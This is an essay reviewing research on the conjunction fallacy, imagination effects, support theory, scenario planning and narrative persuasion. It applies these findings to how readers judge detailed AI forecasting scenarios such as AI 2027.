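Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who get the Linda problem wrong are giving an intelligent answer to a different question. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. If the question were purely mathematical, the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant, because she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, whatever she is like. People therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the sketch relevant, such as "plausible" or "believable".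 In that sense, "feminist bank teller" may well be the better answer.

To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual choice and broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to paraphrase the word "probability" for someone who was still learning German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of those 15 students gave no mathematical paraphrase. In another study, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each category, which gave them a use for the sketch of her. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%, a larger drop that the researchers could not explain.

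Asking for frequencies reduced violations of the conjunction rule the most. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists, and how many were both. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in the next. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 16 of 24 broke it.

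Tversky and Kahneman had discovered the frequency effect themselves. In a version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men fit each description. They thought counting individuals helped people see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the word "frequency" mattered more, because it is much less ambiguous than "probability".

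These students judged both the conjunction and its parts. In a 1996 study by Kahneman and Tversky, most students who estimated the numbers of both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists" obeyed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the average was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig replied that "and" can also join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In his own study, the difference disappeared when he used the unambiguous phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

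Kahneman and Hertwig then ran three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They used a different group for each description and varied the number of other categories, or fillers, that people had to judge. Hertwig had proposed the phrase "and are", as in "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", expecting it to remove the ambiguity, while Kahneman expected the error to persist. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reported a preregistered repeat of the test, run online with 1,032 people and no fillers. The table shows each group's average estimate of how many of 100 people like Linda would fit the description.

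| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction about "and are" held only in the second experiment and failed in the large replication, which also used no fillers. So the ambiguity of "and" can't explain most of the Linda effect. But the effect isn't universal. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, and asked whether people like him are Republicans, artists or both. The replication found no conjunction effect for James, and the original experiments found one only sometimes.

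One likely reason is that the two parts were closer in likelihood. In the replication, people estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists and 10 were bank tellers, and that 36 of 100 people like James were artists and 18 were Republicans. Mellers and colleagues had suspected that a small gap explained why James produced no effect in their first experiment. If so, a scenario can mislead most when it combines a very likely development, such as growing rivalry over AI chips, with a very unlikely one, such as human extinction.

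### Separate groups and real bets

Another objection is that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist" when the feminist version is next to it. In a 2006 mailing list post, *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky dismissed this as an old hypothesis that experiments had refuted many times.

Testing separate groups answers this objection better than a common reply does. The forecasters in Istanbul who rated a break in relations never saw the version with Poland, so they had no reason to assume that the question ruled out an invasion. The common reply, found in a passage Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, is that most bank tellers, even former protesters, are probably not active feminists, so people should rank the plain statement higher even if they take it to mean that Linda is not a feminist. But a participant could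 reasonably think that most bank tellers like Linda are feminists.

Experiments that show each version to a separate group also come closer to how people read scenarios. Someone who reads AI 2027 sees only the full scenario, with no shorter version to compare it to, so nothing prompts her to notice that it contains a simpler claim.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the word "probability" caused the error by removing it and offering money. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones that would be rolled 20 times. Players chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra green roll at the start, so it can never appear without the first. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer sequence, apparently because it contained more green.

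Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that players may have thought they were betting on the numbers of reds and greens, in any order. On that reading, the longer sequence is about twice as likely, at 8.2% against 4.1%. Players may have read the bet that way, though the instructions asked for a sequence. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the arguments for both answers, 76% accepted the correct one, so most of them could follow the bet once someone had explained it, but this doesn't show how the original players understood it.

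Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, pooled studies with 3,276 participants and found that monetary incentives improved performance by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect that most of the individual studies had not detected. Lack of effort thus seems to cause some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

### Yudkowsky's warning about futurists

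Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) retells several of these experiments, including the Istanbul study, and applies them to people who predict the future. It ends by asking readers whether they have a favourite futurist and how many details that person adds to each prediction. The essay is on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo later posted *What 2026 looks like*, so its warning was familiar in the community that produced AI 2027 long before that scenario was written.

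Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Burdensome Details* (2007), recommends taking each detail separately and asking how anyone could know it. In one of his examples, China refuses to abide by an international agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. A reader following his advice would ask how the storyteller knows that it will be China. The same question applies to AI 2027, though its writers at least give reasons for their choice.

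Yudkowsky also writes that a futurist will often present a package of strange ideas, support one of them well, and leave the audience feeling that he has supported them all. A reader of AI 2027 could make this mistake by trusting its story about what goals AI systems will have because its charts of computing power are convincing.

His numerical advice is less useful. He thinks the forecasters should have been shocked by the word "and" and cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. The average estimate for the invasion and the break was about 3.4 times the average for the break alone, so dividing by 3.4 would only have made the two equal. No fixed penalty can be right either, since some details lower the probability far more than others. A deeper problem, which one commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* raised, is that a forecaster who sees only the detailed version doesn't know what she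 would have said about the simpler one. Even if she did, she couldn't tell whether the high estimate was too high or the low one too low.

Yudkowsky gave a talk on the same theme in 2009, and The New Atlantis (2009) called his example ridiculous because "plausible" doesn't mean "probable". This objection is close to Hertwig and Gigerenzer's, and it is a fair criticism of the Linda problem. It is weaker as a defense of scenarios, because a reader who finds a future plausible may well plan for it as though she had judged it probable. Alexander hoped that AI 2027 would make a short timeline "feel plausible", and a scenario that does so encourages readers to plan this way.

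### When detail is a good reason for belief

Some apparent errors could be sensible responses to something other than probability, such as how informative an answer is. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to be right. They doubt that this explains the fallacy, because people also make the error in numerical estimates and bets, where a more informative answer has no advantage.

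Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori have proposed that people in these experiments are reporting how strongly the evidence supports a statement instead of how probable the statement is. Suppose that, before reading the sketch, you think there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 0.5% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. After reading it, you change these to 3% and 2%. The sketch has made it less likely that she is a bank teller and four times as likely that she is a feminist one. The evidence therefore supports "feminist bank teller" more strongly, even though "bank teller" is still more probable.

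Something similar can happen with news about AI. Suppose a new AI agent turns out to be unexpectedly good at research. A reader might reasonably raise her probability for the exact story of AI 2027 from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, and her probability for the general claim that companies will soon automate AI research from 30% to 40%. The story's probability has risen fivefold and the general claim's by only a third, so she is right to feel that the news fits the story, but the general claim is still 8,000 times as probable.

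This account works less well for the forecasters in Istanbul, because they had no sketch or other new evidence. Perhaps a better explanation is that they learned something from the question itself. Nick Tarleton, commenting on *Burdensome Details*, imagines forecasters who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland but, once someone mentions it, realise that it is fairly likely and would cause a break. They can sensibly give a higher estimate than colleagues who never thought of it. The conjunction rule shows that the two groups' estimates can't both be right, but it doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who rated the bare event may have been too confident that nothing would go wrong. Similarly, someone who reads about stolen model weights for the first time may have good reason to think a close race more likely, provided she still thinks the race more likely than the race and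 the theft together.

Details can also make a general claim easier to check. Another commenter on the essay, Hastings, makes this point with an enormous number, but a small one also works. You may not know whether 8,633 is prime, but if someone tells you that it is 89 times 97, you can confirm in a minute that it isn't. Similarly, a scenario can show how many chips a data centre would need and how much electricity they would use. A reader who checks the arithmetic has a better reason to believe that the data centre is feasible, though not that anyone will build it.

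### Informed sources and cheap details

A third commenter, FiftyTwo, suggests that our sense of what is likely to be true developed partly to detect lies. If someone accuses a neighbour of bad behaviour and can say when and where it happened, we take the accusation more seriously, which can be good reasoning.

Suppose that half of the people who spread rumours about company mergers have seen the documents and are always right. The other half are guessing and are right about the merger one time in five. Those who have seen the documents give an exact date 80% of the time, while the guessers give one only 10% of the time and always get the date wrong. A rumour with a date then has a 91% chance of being right about the merger, compared with about 35% for a rumour without one. After hearing a rumour with a date, you could be 89% sure of both the merger and its date, which is far more than the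 35% you would give the merger alone after hearing a rumour without one. These estimates don't break the conjunction rule, because they rest on different evidence. Given the same dated rumour, the merger alone (91%) is still more probable than the merger and the date together (89%).

The inference depends on informed people giving details more often than uninformed people do. If the guessers also gave a date 80% of the time, the date would not help you identify who had seen the documents, and the chance of a merger would be 60% with or without a date.

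Writers of AI scenarios guess most of the details. Nobody has seen documents from 2027, and a writer can choose a power plant or a month in a few minutes without understanding AI. The Pentagon contract in AI 2027, an admitted guess, is one such detail. Trusting people more when they give specifics is a good rule elsewhere, but the contract is no reason to trust these writers more.

Other details are harder to fake. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, so a scene about how managers at an AI company react to an alarming test result could reflect real knowledge, and people who have worked at such a company could tell readers whether it does. Keeping a chain of estimates consistent from one year to the next also takes more skill than listing dates. Such details give readers reason to think that the writers know a good deal about AI companies and computing power, but much weaker reason to trust them on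 how a president will behave in a crisis or what goals a superintelligence will have, because nobody has comparable inside knowledge of those subjects.

### From two events to a book-length story

None of these experiments used texts nearly as long as AI 2027. The longest of Tversky and Kahneman's scenarios about the future joins two events in one sentence, and the sketches of Linda and James are each a short paragraph. On longer chains of events, Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1976 paper by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein rather than their own results. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, Mellers and colleagues, and Chandrashekar and colleagues also kept their material short because they were testing explanations of the original effect.

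There is some reason to expect readers to make larger errors with longer stories. The true probability falls with every added detail, so a reader who doesn't lower her estimate to match will overestimate a long story more than a short one, even if the details don't persuade her. In the earlier example of a story with ten likely details, a reader who judged the whole story by how reasonable a typical detail seemed would put its probability near 80% instead of 11%.

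But a long story also gives readers more to disagree with. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the two parts of a conjunction clashed, as in "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", and one unbelievable chapter might similarly make a whole scenario less convincing. Readers also know that a long story is partly invented. If asked for the probability that every event in AI 2027 would happen as written, many would probably say, correctly, that it was close to zero.

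The Istanbul experiment also can't show which of two errors the forecasters made, the first two of the four that critics of AI scenarios worry about. The forecasters who read about Poland estimated the probability that the invasion and a break in US–Soviet relations would both happen, but nobody then asked them about the break alone. If they had put it at 0.5%, the scenario would have changed their view of US–Soviet relations in general, which is the first error. If they had put it at 0.14%, like the other group, they would have overrated the scenario without changing their minds about anything else, which is the second.

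To do so for AI 2027, researchers would randomly assign people to read the full story, a one-page outline of the same events, or only the claim that companies will soon automate AI research. They would then ask everyone about the claim, and the first two groups about the story as well.

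## How imagining and itemising futures changes judged likelihood

Just imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely. Psychologists have tested this by asking about the outcome itself, such as who will win an election, so their results bear directly on whether a story could make readers overestimate how likely the general claim it illustrates is to be true. Listing the separate ways an outcome could happen often has a similar effect. Both effects have exceptions, and in some experiments the extra detail made the outcome seem less likely.

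### The simulation heuristic

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggest that people answer many questions about the future by running a rough model of the situation in their heads. One of their examples is the chance that American forces will intervene to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields within ten years. You try to imagine believable steps from the present to the intervention, and if you can do so easily, you judge the intervention likely.

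This is often sensible, because an outcome that you can reach only by assuming several coincidences probably is unlikely. But how easily you can imagine something also depends on whether someone has worked out the steps for you. Kahneman and Tversky thought a scenario is especially satisfying when the path to the outcome isn't obvious, because the steps in between then raise people's estimate of the outcome. AI 2027 fits this description well, since it lays out how the unreliable AI agents of 2025 might lead to human extinction, which few readers could have worked out themselves.

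They had also noticed, informally, that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. Someone who goes by the weakest link will find a story with twelve steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, more plausible than a story with three steps, each 70% likely given the ones before. Yet the longer story has only a 7% chance of coming true, and the shorter one has a 34% chance. She overestimates the chance of that exact story, and if she can't think of another route to its conclusion, she will probably overestimate the chance of the conclusion too.

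Kahneman and Tversky's own experiments were about the past. Students read about Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car, and then completed the thought "If only...". When Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 answers changed the route, compared with 8 when he had taken his regular one. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. People imagined a different past by changing something unusual back to normal, rather than swapping one arbitrary value for another.

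If readers treat AI 2027 in the same way, they will easily imagine OpenBrain catching the Chinese spies. They may not think to ask what would happen if a training run took seven months instead of four, although that delay could also change who is ahead. They would then neglect a large group of futures that differ from the story only in timing.

Kahneman and Tversky also guessed that people who rely on mental simulation will favour stories with dramatic turning points and underestimate slow, incremental change, though they said research on this was lacking. If they were right, a future in which AI spreads gradually through the economy will seem less likely than it should, partly because it lacks dramatic events.

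### Elections, arrests and an invented disease

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely than the others to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, a prestigious postseason game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, people who also had to explain the imagined outcome gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

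The students had learned nothing new about Carter or the football team, so better information can't explain the difference between the groups. At least one group must have been less accurate than it could have been. The football result also suggests that the effect may not spread to every related judgment. For example, someone who finishes AI 2027 might become more worried about a takeover without changing her forecast of how fast AI companies' revenue will grow.

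Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as what they expect. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. This result needn't involve a mistake about probability, since a homeowner who pictures an evening of films may simply realise that she would like having cable.

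In an experiment first published in 1985, Sherman and colleagues had students read about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine the disease made students think they were less likely to catch it.

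Without a story, an AI takeover may be hard to picture, like the inflamed liver. Someone who tries to picture it and fails may conclude that it won't happen, which is a poor reason for a low estimate. A readable scenario could raise her estimate by making a takeover easier to picture, but whether that makes her more accurate depends on how likely a takeover is.

Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), attributes the increase in confidence to people temporarily assuming that a possibility is true, rather than to how easily they can imagine it. People make this assumption when they imagine or explain a possibility, and then ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information in ways that favour that possibility over the alternatives. Koehler argues that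 any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to increase their confidence in it.

If so, reading a scenario could lead people to overrate its general claim and neglect other futures. Writing one could distort the author's judgment more. Kokotajlo's year-by-year method in *What 2026 looks like* resembles what participants in these experiments did, but he had to treat his story as true for much longer. The AI Futures Project has itself warned of this effect. But the experiments mostly involved students making quick judgments about topics they had no special reason to study, and an author who spends months on a scenario also has time to find problems with it.

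The review also suggests that temporarily treating a competing possibility as true can reduce the bias. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested this in the 1990s by asking some people to explain two possible outcomes of an event instead of one. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if people found it plausible. A reader who wants to correct for the influence of AI 2027 should therefore work through a rival future that she takes seriously. An implausible one, such as all AI companies going bankrupt next month, probably wouldn't help.

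### Support theory

The usual way to present several possibilities is to list them, and Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why the list itself can change people's estimates. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. They compare the support for a description, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind, with the support for the alternative:

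Judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H, and s(A) is the support for its alternative. Suppose one reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" a support of 2 and "AI causes no catastrophe by 2040" a support of 6. She judges the probability of a catastrophe to be 2/8, or 25%. The description "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040 through a pandemic, a cyberattack, a war or in some other way" covers the same event, but the list may remind her of dangers she had overlooked and make others more salient. If this raises the support for a catastrophe to 4, her estimate rises to 4/10, or 40%.

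This is called unpacking, and it can also lower the estimate. If a writer instead lists ways for things to go well, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 6 to 14, the reader's estimate of a catastrophe falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. So a writer can influence the reader's estimate by choosing which outcome to itemise.

Unpacking an event means listing different ways it could happen, so each new item adds another route to it. Adding detail to a story adds steps that must all happen for the story to come true, and AI 2027 consists mostly of such steps. Yudkowsky and Soares use unpacking when they sketch three alternative openings for their story about Sable. Support theory predicts that these openings will make the book's thesis seem more likely, even to a reader who had already allowed for such routes.

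### Doctors' estimates

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. All read about the same 67-year-old man, who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
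| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about because nobody had described the others. Every group's average estimate was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. This comparison is useful because most experiments of this kind can show that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not that any particular estimate is too high.

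When the only alternative to an outcome is its plain opposite, people don't seem to overrate the one they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 149 medical students the same case. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%.

In another test, 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young actress with abdominal pain. Some estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% in the short list, but the same possibilities got a total of 69% in the long one, and the average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors with the short list surely knew about appendicitis, but they gave it less weight than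 their colleagues who saw it named.

This is the best evidence in these studies for the worry that a scenario makes readers neglect other futures. Someone who has read AI 2027 and nothing else about the future of AI has one possibility described in detail and the rest left vague, which puts her in much the same position as the doctors with the short list.

Unpacking also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. Both versions of the description said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also named several more serious conditions, 32% did.

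Some of this may be reasonable. Eva and Brooks argue in *Generating Support* (1999) that naming examples makes a category seem larger, and that a larger category deserves a higher probability. They cite research in which medical students and students of vehicle technology lowered their rating of a diagnosis when they saw more alternatives. The rating fell further when the alternatives were more likely, but even implausible ones had some effect. A newcomer to AI who reads about ten obstacles to automated research might infer that there are many more. That inference is good only if a writer would have struggled to list ten obstacles had there been few serious ones.

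Redelmeier and colleagues consider a related objection, that the doctors took a question about an outcome as a hint that it was fairly likely. They doubt this explains much, because the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and because such hints should also have pushed the two-outcome total above 100%. They advise breaking down broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI scenarios, that means comparing AI 2027 with other detailed stories rather than with "something else", or comparing the claim that companies will soon automate AI research with the claim that they won't.

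### When naming the parts lowers the estimate

According to support theory, unpacking a possibility should never make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that it can. In one problem, students read about Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group estimated how likely it was that she hates some types of pets, and another that she "hates horses or some other types of pets". Horses are an untypical example of a pet that a child like Sarah would hate. Across all the problems, the average estimate was 56.2 out of 100 for the plain question and 44.6 for the version with an untypical example. With a typical example, such as tarantulas, the average was 57.3, which was not clearly different from the plain question.

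Their explanation is that people think of a category in terms of its typical members. Naming tarantulas adds little, because people who hear the plain question already have such animals in mind. Naming horses makes them judge something they find hard to believe, and they seem to average it in with the rest instead of adding it on. Other students memorised a list containing the word "horses" before they answered the plain question. Their estimates hardly changed, so the untypical example had to be part of the question to have an effect.

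Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, in which listing typical examples had no effect on people's estimates and listing untypical ones lowered them. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also report conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%. The results from the doctors still stand, but these findings make it hard to predict whether a given list will raise or lower people's estimates.

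A strange scenario, such as Sable's cancer-causing virus, could therefore make readers underrate the general claim. If readers judge "an AI takes power by causing rare cancers, or in some other way" as students judged the question about horses, they will think it less likely than "an AI takes power". That would be as much of an error as overrating the claim, which is what critics worry about. The effect would also give writers a reason to choose details that readers find typical, even where stranger ones are equally likely.

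Attaching numbers to the parts can also lower estimates. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told every participant that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. Participants then rated the likelihood on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 among people who read about a single kind of flea and 61 among those who read about seven kinds, an increase that support theory predicts. It was 48 among those who also read the probability of infection from each of the seven kinds. Karmarkar and Kupor think that seeing several small numbers makes people dwell on why the outcome might not happen.

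The effect appeared even when the extra cause made the outcome slightly more probable. Participants were told that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. They thought it was less likely to cause a headache when they were told that it also did so in another 0.001% of people through a second protein, even though they had read the correct total in both cases.

This complicates Marcus's reasonable request that scenario writers put a probability on each long shot. The numbers would help careful readers calculate the overall probability, but less careful readers might see a list of small percentages and judge the general claim less likely than the writers' own total. The experiments involved separate causes, any one of which was enough, so they apply better to a list of routes to catastrophe than to the successive steps of AI 2027.

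### Why several scenarios may not help

People who worry that a single scenario will dominate readers' thinking often recommend writing several. This should make readers less likely to neglect other futures, but it can create another problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this problem when he tested scenario exercises on experts, as he reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

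Tetlock asked experts about the possible futures of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. The experts estimated the probabilities of broad outcomes and of more specific scenarios that could lead to them. After they had worked through the scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. They had found something plausible in each story and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

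Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their estimates more. Tetlock attributes this to their open-mindedness, which let them see how almost any of the scenarios might happen. Hedgehogs more easily dismissed the ones that didn't fit their big idea.

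Dividing every estimate by the sum corrects the total, but it doesn't necessarily restore the original proportions. A reader might give a 20% chance to rapid automation of AI research, 20% to a long stall and 60% to something in between. She then reads a detailed story about rapid automation and another about a stall, and raises each of those estimates to 40% while leaving the middle at 60%. Dividing by the new total of 140% gives about 29% for each of the futures she read about and 43% for the middle, so those two futures have still gained at the expense of the middle one.

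The advice to write several scenarios therefore needs two additions. The set should include undramatic futures in comparable detail, and readers should estimate all the probabilities together, so that raising one forces them to lower another. Even then, how the writer divides up the futures will affect readers' estimates. For example, three stories about fast AI progress and one about slow progress could make fast progress seem more likely than one story about each would.

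This problem mainly concerns general claims, since the outcomes in Tetlock's exercises were broad. It could also affect authors, who have to find each scenario plausible in order to write it. But Tetlock's experts made their estimates during an exercise he set up, so we can't infer from his results how much probability people give to a published story they read once for interest.

### Forecasters and managers

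Managers usually want scenarios to make them less sure of a single forecast. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, tested whether scenarios have this effect in experiments published in 1993. He asked business students for confidence ranges, such as the lowest and highest values they thought reasonable for some future quantity, and found that working with scenarios tended to widen these ranges. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that the method uses one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a detailed story about an unwelcome future gets them to take it seriously.

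This is a real defence of detail, even if readers judge probabilities badly. A manager who was certain that oil prices would stay stable may be better off overestimating the chance of a collapse after reading a story about one. An investor who assumed that AI could only be good for share prices could benefit from the Citrini memo in the same way. A reader who already expected a slump is less likely to benefit.

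Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that people who read scenarios before forecasting reported more confidence in their forecasts, but those who read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges. So a reader can feel better informed while acknowledging more uncertainty. Whether the scenarios seem to have made her overconfident depends on whether one looks at her reported confidence or her range.

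In a 2019 experiment by Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal, participants saw a product's past demand, forecast the next period and decided how much to produce. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. This group forecast less accurately than participants who saw only the past figures, and their production decisions were further from the best ones. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If demand had just been above average, they paid more attention to the optimistic scenario and treated what could have been random variation as the start of a trend.

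Readers neglected the other future even though both scenarios were on the page. The equivalent in AI would be to read AI 2027 alongside an equally detailed story about a slowdown, then believe the first after an impressive new model and the second after a disappointing one. Giving readers a balanced pair of scenarios may therefore not stop them from picking whichever one fits recent news.

### The dispute over energy scenarios

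Climate researchers had a similar argument long before the current AI scenarios. To estimate how much the planet will warm, they need to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the rest of the century, which depends on population, economic growth and technology. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios, based on four storylines about how the world might develop, without saying how likely any of them was.

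Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised this approach in Climatic Change in 2008. They pointed out that past projections of energy use had been systematically overconfident, and argued that detailed storylines would make the overconfidence worse. The more detail a storyline has, the more probable most people will think it is, and the harder they will find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Analysts who work with a few such stories are then likely to underestimate the range of possible futures. Morgan and Keith wanted projections that gave probabilities and suited the needs of particular decision makers.

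Morgan and Keith combine the conjunction effect with the effects of imagining, and they apply their argument to people who write scenarios as well as people who read them. Their main concern is that scenarios lead people to neglect other futures. For example, if four storylines lead to emissions of between 10 and 30 billion tonnes in some year, an analyst who has spent months with them may come to treat 30 billion as the upper limit, although nobody chose it as one. But Morgan and Keith relied mostly on psychological research from other fields and did not run an experiment on people who use energy scenarios. Schoemaker's results with students suggest that scenarios can have the opposite effect, at least when people use them to question what they already believe.

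Defenders of the storylines say they keep a model's assumptions consistent. An energy model needs hundreds of assumptions, and a storyline helps its users avoid combining, say, very rapid economic growth in poor countries with no improvement in those countries' energy technology. A shared set of storylines also lets research groups compare their results, because they all start from the same inputs. Neither benefit requires anyone to think a storyline is probable.

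The refusal to give probabilities is harder to defend. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that if the experts didn't assign probabilities, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do, and that probabilities for social developments don't have the same basis as those in the natural sciences. This is a good reason not to present probabilities for emissions as precise. But someone deciding how high to build a sea wall still has to judge which futures are likely, and her judgment will be less informed without the experts' estimates.

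The defence from consistency also applies to AI 2027, whose authors had to make chips, electricity, money and research progress fit together. The defence from shared inputs mostly doesn't apply, because AI 2027 is a single best guess written for the public, not a common starting point for research groups. Its readers are also less likely than energy modellers to have three other storylines to compare it with.

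## What stories and vivid detail do to readers' beliefs

Stories can change what people believe about the real world, even when readers know the story is fiction. Psychologists who study this usually ask readers how much they agree with the ideas a story implies, how they feel about an issue, or what they intend to do. They seldom ask how probable something is. Their results are therefore better evidence on whether a scenario makes readers worry more about AI than on whether it makes them overestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

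### How a story persuades

Transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, with her attention, imagery and feelings all engaged. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared such a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned this comparison into a theory of persuasion. They also wrote a questionnaire to measure transportation, with questions such as whether readers could picture themselves in the scene and whether their minds wandered.

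According to the theory, an absorbed reader concentrates on the plot and loses access to some of the facts she would normally check it against. Someone gripped by the scene in which OpenBrain's researchers catch their AI lying wants to know what they will do next, and probably isn't asking whether today's training methods could produce such an AI. So she argues with the text less than she would with an editorial. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people believe what they read by default and need some effort to disbelieve it, which a reader enjoying a story has little wish to stop and make.

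Absorption may change beliefs in two other ways. Events a reader pictures clearly can come to resemble her own experience, which strongly shapes attitudes, and her feelings for a character can lead her to give that character's beliefs more weight. When she finishes the story, she keeps some of the beliefs it implied, although nobody has argued for them.

In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) also say that transportation may reduce readers' resistance to persuasion. They stress that how absorbed someone becomes depends on the reader and the situation as well as the text. A scenario can also persuade through good arguments like those in AI 2027's research supplements.

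### Green and Brock's experiments

In the first three of their four experiments, Green and Brock gave students "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in a bestselling book. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs to death a little girl who is out with her older sister. The students then estimated how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, from every ten minutes to every month, and how often this happens at an Ohio mall, from once every 50 years to once a week, choosing each time from eight options. They also answered questions about the freedom of psychiatric patients and whether the world is just.

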